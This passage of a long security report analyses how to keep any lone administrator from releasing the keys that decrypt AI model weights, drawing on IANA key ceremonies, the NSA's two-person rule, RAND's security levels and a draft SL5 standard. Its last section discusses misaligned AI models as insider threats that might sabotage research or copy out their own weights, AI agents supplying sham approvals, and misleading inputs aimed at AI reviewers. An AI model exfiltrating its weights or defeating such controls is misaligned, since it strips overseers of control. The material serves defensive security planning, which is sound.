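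The delay did no damage because IANA schedules ceremonies well before Verisign needs the signatures, at least 33 days ahead under the current procedure. A server waiting for the key to decrypt model weights doesn't have that margin.

When the pandemic then kept officers away, IANA considered in March 2020 using their cards without them, either by having them send in their keys or by drilling the deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies replied, in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020), that he hoped confidence didn't depend only on the volunteer officers, since anyone could watch the process and an outside firm audited it every year.

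Four volunteers sent their keys to IANA staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reports that the ceremony covered nine months of signatures instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal one could take place.

The HSM still received the cards it required, but it could not detect that the outsiders were absent. For that one day, the organisation that the outsiders were meant to check controlled everything needed to sign. The openness of the process was a reasonable substitute for their check, because people could inspect what IANA had signed. Openness would protect model weights much less, because filming an unauthorised decryption does not undo it.

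IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still lets staff drill the deposit boxes if the officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire, provided that staff film the event and sign statements about it. The operator can therefore bypass its outside quorum, but it must leave a record of doing so. A developer that writes an emergency procedure for a weight key should decide in advance who may declare the emergency, because the quorum protects very little if the key administrator can declare one alone.

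Ageing hardware can also force administrators to replace a key. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that IANA generated a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because the manufacturer had stopped supporting its HSMs. IANA bought HSMs from another vendor and generated a new key in 2024.

### The odds of a corrupt quorum

IANA says the probability of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest. It cites no evidence for the 5 per cent and doesn't show the calculation, but the published staffing figures are enough to attempt it.

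If each of $N$ holders is corrupt with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least $M$ of them are corrupt is

$$P = \sum_{i=M}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i}$$

Under a two-of-three rule, if each holder has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being corrupt, the probability that exactly two are corrupt is $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 = 0.0071$, and the probability that all three are is $0.05^3 = 0.0001$. The chance that corrupt holders can form a quorum is therefore about 0.73 per cent. The same formula gives the chance that too few honest holders turn up, assuming each holder is available 90 per cent of the time.

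| Rule | A corrupt quorum exists | Too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

A three-of-seven quorum is safer than two-of-three because three holders must collude instead of two, and it is more reliable because it still works with four holders missing instead of one. This is a good argument for appointing more holders than a small team naturally would. IANA's choice of five of seven for recovery also makes sense, since it hopes never to need a recovery and can wait for people to travel.

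The officers' quorum alone is nowhere near one in a million, since 0.38 per cent is about one in 270. The other roles supply the rest. Each has two people per facility, so the chance that at least one of the two is corrupt is $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. For all four staff positions and three officers:

$$0.0975^4 \times 0.00376 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-7}$$

That is about one in three million, so IANA's claim holds on these numbers, but not by much. IANA would prefer four administrators and four witnesses, who may work at either site. With four of each, the result rises to about 1.2 in a million, because a conspirator has more people to choose from. The dishonesty rate matters far more, since raising it from 5 to 10 per cent increases the original figure roughly a hundredfold, to about 33 in a million.

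### When the holders fail together

All of these figures assume independence, but the jammed safe would stop seven officers as easily as one. The 0.02 per cent in the table doesn't account for that kind of failure.

Corruption can be shared too. Suppose a company's seven approvers all use the same help desk, and one technician there can reset any approver's password and login device. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone corrupts or tricks that technician, the probability of a corrupt quorum under a rule of three from seven becomes

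$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0038 \approx 1.4\%$$

For a two-of-three quorum, the risk is 1.7 per cent. Going from three people to seven cut the risk by nearly half when the holders were independent, but it makes little difference when they share a help desk. The company would do better to secure the help desk, for instance by requiring a second approver to appear in person before anyone resets another approver's login.

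A fleet of identical laptops creates the same problem. Whoever manages the fleet can install software on all seven machines, and that software might sign requests in the approvers' names. A faulty update could also lock out all seven at once. Keeping each signing key on a separate smartcard makes the key harder to copy, but malicious software might still send the card a different request to sign from the one shown on the screen.

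Approvers who share a manager may not decide independently, and this problem is harder to see on a diagram. If three approvers report to the same director, and the director asks for a release tonight, all three may sign just because the director asked. IANA avoids this by choosing volunteer officers who don't work for it and aren't under contract to carry out their duties. A developer is unlikely to give outsiders a say in every server update, but it could choose approvers from security, legal and research, and have one of them report to the board.

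### The NSA's two-person rule

Snowden's disclosures led the NSA to announce that system administrators would need a second person for certain work. *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (emptywheel, 2016) mentions a requirement that two people be present and notes that Congress had asked for an audit of the agency's controls on privileged users. The agency drew up 40 measures in all.

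The Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined seven of the NSA's Secure-the-Net initiatives at four facilities between January and July 2016, according to the security company Sophos. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret until a redacted version came out in 2017.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA had fully or partly implemented four of the seven measures, among them two-person access. SC Media's *DoD faults NSA for lax security implementations* lists all seven, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. FCW doesn't count the other three as implemented: reducing the number of people with privileged access, reducing the number allowed to move data on removable media, and overseeing what privileged users did, which is the NSA's equivalent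 of having someone read the log.

Even the two-person measure had gaps. The Register quotes the finding that the agency "did not consistently secure server racks" and had no guidance on key management, which probably refers to keys for the rack doors, since the passage is about racks. Requiring a second person at the entrance is less useful if the racks inside are unsecured. A rule about rooms also doesn't restrict an administrator who logs in from a desk, and Government Executive (2017) reports that the agency had not fully introduced two-stage login for its high-level administrators.

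The NSA had kept lists of its privileged users in spreadsheets, which became corrupted and were no longer available, according to the New York Times article *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says*. The agency revoked users' access and made them reapply, but the inspector general concluded that this had not significantly reduced the number of privileged users. The agency's chief information officer replied that the extensive progress was good news and that nobody could eliminate all risk from insiders.

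He had a point, and the audit doesn't report that anyone stole files through these gaps. But the NSA had a strong motive, a large budget and three years, and its two-person rule was still incomplete. A developer that announces such a rule for its weight keys should expect similar gaps. Every quarter, it could check that the list of approvers is current and attempt a release with one approval too few. The attempt should fail, and someone should call to ask why it was made.

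### Threats, bribes and published names

A quorum protects a threatened holder only if the person making the threat believes the holder can't comply alone. A company therefore has a reason to disclose that the rule exists, even if it keeps the holders' names private.

IANA publishes the names and countries of citizenship of its volunteers, so a coercer could approach them one at a time, starting with whoever seems most vulnerable. Under a rule of three from seven, the coercer needs only the three weakest, so adding holders without raising the quorum gives the coercer more choice. But each approach risks exposure. If each threatened person has a 50 per cent chance of telling someone, a coercer who needs one holder escapes notice half the time, and one who needs three does so only one time in eight. This again assumes that the holders decide independently.

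Publishing the officers' names does IANA limited harm, because three officers' keys are of little use without the staff and the safes. An AI developer whose approvers sign on their laptops at home lacks that second layer of protection. It should assume that a determined outsider can learn the approvers' names from professional profiles or a former colleague.

IANA's recovery shares are spread over distant locations, which makes coercion harder. Anyone who wanted five of them would have to operate in several places, and a single government might not have authority over all the holders. IANA's HSMs don't have the same protection, because both of its signing facilities are in the United States. Distance also caused problems for IANA when its officers couldn't travel.

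A duress signal is a special PIN or phrase that seems to work normally but alerts colleagues. IANA's shared, published PIN can't serve this purpose. For a weight key, the signal also needs a delay, because an HSM can decrypt a data key before anyone reads the alert. A company could make every release to a person wait 12 hours after approval. A threatened approver could then comply and give the signal, leaving colleagues time to block the release and call the police.

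Some insiders steal secrets without being threatened. Peter Williams, the Australian former general manager of a US defence contractor, admitted stealing eight components of secret hacking tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the loss to his employer at $35 million. The broker agreed in written contracts to make further payments for support after each sale. A judge sentenced Williams in February 2026.

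The announcement doesn't include how Williams copied the components or whether anyone had to approve his access, so it is unclear whether a quorum would have stopped him. His case does show that a senior employee may sell national-security secrets abroad for years. His employer had several chances to catch him because he sold the secrets piece by piece, but a thief needs to take a model's weights only once.

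Seniority also affects how many independent approvals a quorum provides, because subordinates tend to approve a general manager's request without asking why. A developer may be tempted to make its most senior people approvers because they seem the most trustworthy.

### Approving a request that nobody can check

An approver who can't tell what a request will do must rely on the requester's description. Refusing may delay a launch and offend a colleague, while approving has no immediate downside for the approver. Someone who has signed a hundred genuine requests will probably sign the next one too. In a quorum of three, each approver may also assume that one of the others has checked the request.

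This habit undoes the calculation in the table. Suppose all seven holders are willing to sign whatever a colleague requests. One corrupt holder can then collect the other two signatures from honest people, so the rule of three from seven works like one from seven. The probability that at least one of seven is corrupt is

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%$$

With three holders who sign without looking, the risk is 14.3 per cent. Adding people to a careless quorum raises the risk, because each new member might submit a dishonest request.

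IANA gives its officers a way to check what is being signed. Verisign's signing request has a short fingerprint, a string that changes if anyone alters the file. In one version of the procedure, a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the fingerprint aloud, in the room or over a loudspeaker, so everyone can compare it with their own copy. In the other, the signing computer checks that the request follows from the previous one. The officers also have a published script, so they should notice an unexpected step.

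A weight key needs an equivalent. The approver's screen should show the model, the machine that will receive the data key, the requester and the reason. The HSM should bind the approval to that one operation, which CloudHSM's tokens don't do. The approver should then confirm the request through another channel, such as a call to the team that supposedly needs the model. A company can also occasionally send a false request to see who signs it. If most approvers do, one person can in effect get a request approved alone.

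## What frontier developers disclose about control of their weight keys

Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's key service, so they depend on what the company publishes, which may be vague. For example, "two-person approval for weight access" could apply to the researchers who ask to use a model but not to the administrators who manage its key. RAND's 2024 report introduced a common vocabulary for such claims, with five grades of attacker and five matching security levels, and a task force has since drafted a standard for the highest level. Both documents describe what a developer should do, so they can't show whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind lets one administrator use a weight key unseen. They do show what a developer's own documents would have to cover to answer that question.

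### Five grades of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attacks by the resources behind them.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
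| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker category (OC) with the same number. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, that a system at this level could plausibly be said to stop most OC5 operations.

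A dishonest key administrator falls under RAND's OC3 category of attackers. Insiders have far less money and expertise than a ten-person crime group, but they start with access, and RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer's claim to meet SL2 therefore does not cover threats from its own administrators.

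RAND also asked the experts how often a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. For the most capable OC3 attackers, they estimated that bribery and extortion would each succeed 60 to 80 per cent of the time. These figures are rough averages, and the experts differed widely on attacks through people.

### Keys, approvals and logs at each level

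RAND's levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. The table lists the measures that matter most for a weight key.

| Level | Keys | Approval | Log | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypt the weights with at least a 128-bit key | No multi-person rule | Record which account accessed the weights, and when | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Use 256-bit encryption, and keep all keys in a key management system | Hardware login device for each user | Record every sensitive action where nobody can edit the entry | Regular security training |
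| SL3 | Keep keys on machines with no less secure use | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, for copying the full weights | People check samples, and software looks for anomalies | Background checks, with extensive screening every six months for staff with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Generate the key inside a protected processor and keep it there, when the technology is available | At least 24 hours between proposing and making a change to the code that handles weight access | Hardware prevents editing, for example through a one-way link to a separate network | A programme comparable to the one for US nuclear weapons personnel |
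| SL5 | Allow no recovery of a lost key | Nobody works on the system alone | As SL4 | Physical protection for people who handle sensitive material |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and how well it would stop a key administrator depends on what counts as sensitive. RAND counts any code or configuration file that affects the system's security, which should cover a key policy or a log's retention setting. But its two-person rule is for changes to sensitive code, and on AWS, Nadia could edit a key policy in a web console without touching the code her colleagues review. RAND says nobody should be able to get around the rule through another route. A developer that reports two-person review should therefore say whether its administrators can still change settings directly.

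SL3 also requires security staff to review a sensitive action before it happens. This is a useful check on researchers, but it does little to constrain a key administrator who belongs to the security team, unless someone else does the review.

Some of the measures that would best protect against a lone administrator apply only at SL4 or SL5. One is a ban on key recovery, which begins at SL5 and would prevent recovery through a password reset, a replacement card set or a cloud provider's support desk. Under the ban, a developer that lost the key would also lose the files. A developer could therefore meet RAND's SL3 benchmark and still let one person reset a key user's credential.

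RAND's own list doesn't directly require different people to control the keys and the logs. SL4 does so indirectly, by calling for measures comparable to FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest civilian baseline for cloud services. FedRAMP builds on the NIST catalogue, which requires duties to be separated and limits who manages logging. But RAND says a developer doesn't necessarily need FedRAMP certification, so a company may claim to have reached SL4 based on its own reading of the requirements.

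The SL5 benchmark requires a tamperproof enclosure at "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3 has only four levels. No developer can meet that requirement as written, so a developer that claims SL5 should state the FIPS 140-3 level its hardware has achieved.

### Counting the people with access

RAND suggests no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights at SL3. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through an interface that limits output. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the total number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable.

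A published count of people with access to model weights can be too low if it leaves out those who could give themselves access. If 20 employees have permission to copy the weights and three key administrators can give themselves that permission, the true count is 23. Anyone who can reset one of those 23 people's logins belongs in the count too.

RAND's limits on output would slow a thief even after a key release. In one of its examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, and no more than 50 accounts have such a quota. RAND advises planning as if the useful part of a model were at least ten times smaller than its files, since a thief can compress weights or take only some of them. For a one-terabyte model that leaves 100 gigabytes:

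$$\frac{100\ \text{GB}}{1\ \text{GB per month}} = 100\ \text{months}, \qquad \frac{100\ \text{GB}}{50 \times 1\ \text{GB per month}} = 2\ \text{months}$$

One researcher would need more than eight years, but an account manager who could log in as all 50 researchers would need two months, so the third question, about second identities, matters here too.

Output limits don't protect the data key, which is short enough to pass through almost any of them. They therefore help only if every copy of the encrypted files, including backups, is behind them. Some of the experts called the limits incredibly useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

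### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's top security level into something developers can build. Its participants include AI company decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026. It adds requirements to NIST's catalogue and focuses on those that take years to prepare.

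The draft goes beyond NIST's high baseline, which has no two-person rule. It calls for dual authorisation of privileged actions, especially those involving the most sensitive models "or cryptographic keys protecting them", so it covers key administrators as well as researchers. At least one approver of any operation on the weights must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted of five grades of staff. The developer can enforce the rule by splitting a key or by using software that collects approvals.

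The developer still decides which commands need two people, so it could require two for decryption but not for changes to the log. The draft has no section on audit records because it covers only part of NIST's catalogue, and developers are also expected to follow most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. A developer that cited only this draft would tell outsiders little about who controls its log.

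Vetting for custodians includes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and interviews with the candidate and referees. The draft schedules rescreening every 13 months, compared with every six months in RAND's suggestion for SL3, but adds intensive monitoring in between. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against states, but treat the question as open. They cite the limits of vetting as a reason for dual authorisation, since a second approver reduces the harm when the company has trusted the wrong person.

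The draft's minimum of FIPS 140-3 level 3 applies to the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. For other uses of cryptography, including an HSM that holds weight keys, the draft defers to other frameworks and the developer's own policies.

### Keys that no administrator holds

Both documents describe ways to move keys from administrators' control to the processors that run the model. At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The weight key would originate in that area and never leave it, and only audited, signed code could run there. Azure's attested key release doesn't go as far, because the HSM stores the key and exports it to approved machines.

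When no administrator has a key to release, control of the weights passes to the people who audit and sign the code. A developer that announces confidential computing should therefore say how many people must approve a new version of that code.

Current hardware doesn't yet meet all the requirements in these documents. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial products still excluded such attacks from their threat models. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host computer's main processor to isolate memory, and that current designs can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data. An administrator with physical access to the machines might exploit the lack of protection against physical attack, so developers that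 claim to use confidential computing should also disclose who can enter the data centre.

At Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND would go further and put the weights themselves, not just their keys, inside a device similar to a hardware security module (HSM). The device could run and fine-tune the model but never output its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

### What the documents establish about named companies

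The draft standard's acknowledgments list Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues caution that a listing reflects a person's contribution and is not necessarily an endorsement. A listing is also not evidence that the person's employer follows the draft.

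RAND's 2024 report cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples of voluntary safety frameworks, and judged that such frameworks had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures. That judgment is more than two years old, so it doesn't show what either company does now. RAND's 2026 report on research know-how said that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the report's lower levels, but this is a guess about the industry and doesn't establish what any one company does.

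On this evidence, an outsider can't answer any of the four questions for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The answers have to come from the companies' own documents and from people who have tested the controls. The companies may still have these controls, and may have published information about them.

A developer may also have a good reason to say little. RAND tells developers at SL4 to treat significant details of their weight security as sensitive, so silence about an alarm or a server's location may be a sign of care. Disclosing that a two-person rule exists, however, can help deter threats against administrators.

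### How to read a developer's statement

A developer that writes "We will require two people to approve access to model weights" is making a commitment, and the rule may not exist yet. If it writes "Two people approve every request," it is claiming that the control is already in place, but readers have only the company's word for it. A report from an outside firm that tried and failed to obtain a key with one approval would be much stronger evidence that the control worked, at least on the day of the test.

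All three could still cover only researchers. To cover the lone administrator, the developer would have to answer the four questions for the people who control the decryption key and the audit log.

| Question | What the developer could publish | What an outside tester could try |
|---|---|---|
| Can one person release the key? | How many people must approve a release to a person, and who can change that number | Request a release with one approval too few |
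| Can that person suppress the record? | Whether any key administrator can alter, filter or delete the log | Change a log setting from a key administrator's account |
| Can that person create or reset a second identity to supply a missing approval? | Who can reset an approver's login, and whether that takes two people | Ask the help desk to reset an approver's login |
| Does the attempt leave a record beyond that person's reach that someone reads in time? | Which team reads the log, and its target response time | Use the key on a test file and time the response |

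None of these disclosures would help a thief much. They reveal rules, not names or the location of a server.

RAND's levels already call for outside tests that could fill in the last column. SL2 requires a review and a simulated attack by an accredited outside organisation. At SL3, an elite external team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials, and can ask for any further access it needs. A developer should make sure the team asks for a key administrator's account, because a team with only an ordinary researcher's login could confirm that the two-person rule works without discovering that an administrator can switch it off.

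An outside test also differs from accreditation under the draft standard, which adapts US government rules for secure facilities but makes the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. If a company announced that its facility was accredited under the draft, the accreditation may have come from its own staff.

They should also ask which scale a "level" belongs to. RAND's 2026 report gives algorithmic insights their own five levels and renames the original levels "weight security levels." A company could reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights, but protecting insights at a given level also requires suitable protection for the underlying weights.

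### AI agents as administrators and approvers

AI companies increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to write and run code. An agent that manages servers may need credentials, and whoever sets up its account decides whether those credentials include rights over keys or logs. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company close to fully automating its AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Such a company would have to make that decision often.

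Their draft classes misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. The draft contains no measures specific to this threat. It says that defences against states largely overlap with defences against such models, and that later revisions will probably address the threat more directly.

Some of the draft's general rules would limit agents anyway. Inside the enclaves that hold the weights, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may write code interactively. Experiments that AI models devise and run belong outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. An agent restricted this way couldn't act as a key administrator.

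Whether an agent may approve a request is less clear. NIST's explanation of dual authorisation, which the draft reproduces, refers to "two authorized individuals", and RAND's SL3 rule refers to two people. On a plain reading, an agent's approval doesn't count under either. But approval software checks accounts, so an agent's account can approve requests unless the company blocks it. If Ruth asks for a release and an agent that she configured approves it, the system records two approvals even though only one person was involved.

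Two agents running the same model will often respond the same way to a misleading request, so the second agent adds much less protection than a second person who thinks independently. The draft warns of inputs designed to fool AI code reviewers, and an attacker could aim similar inputs at an AI approver.

A developer could state in a few lines whether any AI agent can release a weight key, change the log or manage accounts, and whether an agent's approval ever counts towards a quorum. The safest policy is to allow none of these. An agent that does need to use a key should have its own account, because if its actions are logged under an engineer's name, someone reading the log can't tell which of them made the request.

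Reading the log is a better job for an agent. It can check every key release within seconds, at any hour, which few security teams can do. It needs permission to read entries and raise an alarm, but no rights over keys. The key administrator should not control its instructions, since anyone who can rewrite them can tell the agent to ignore a release.
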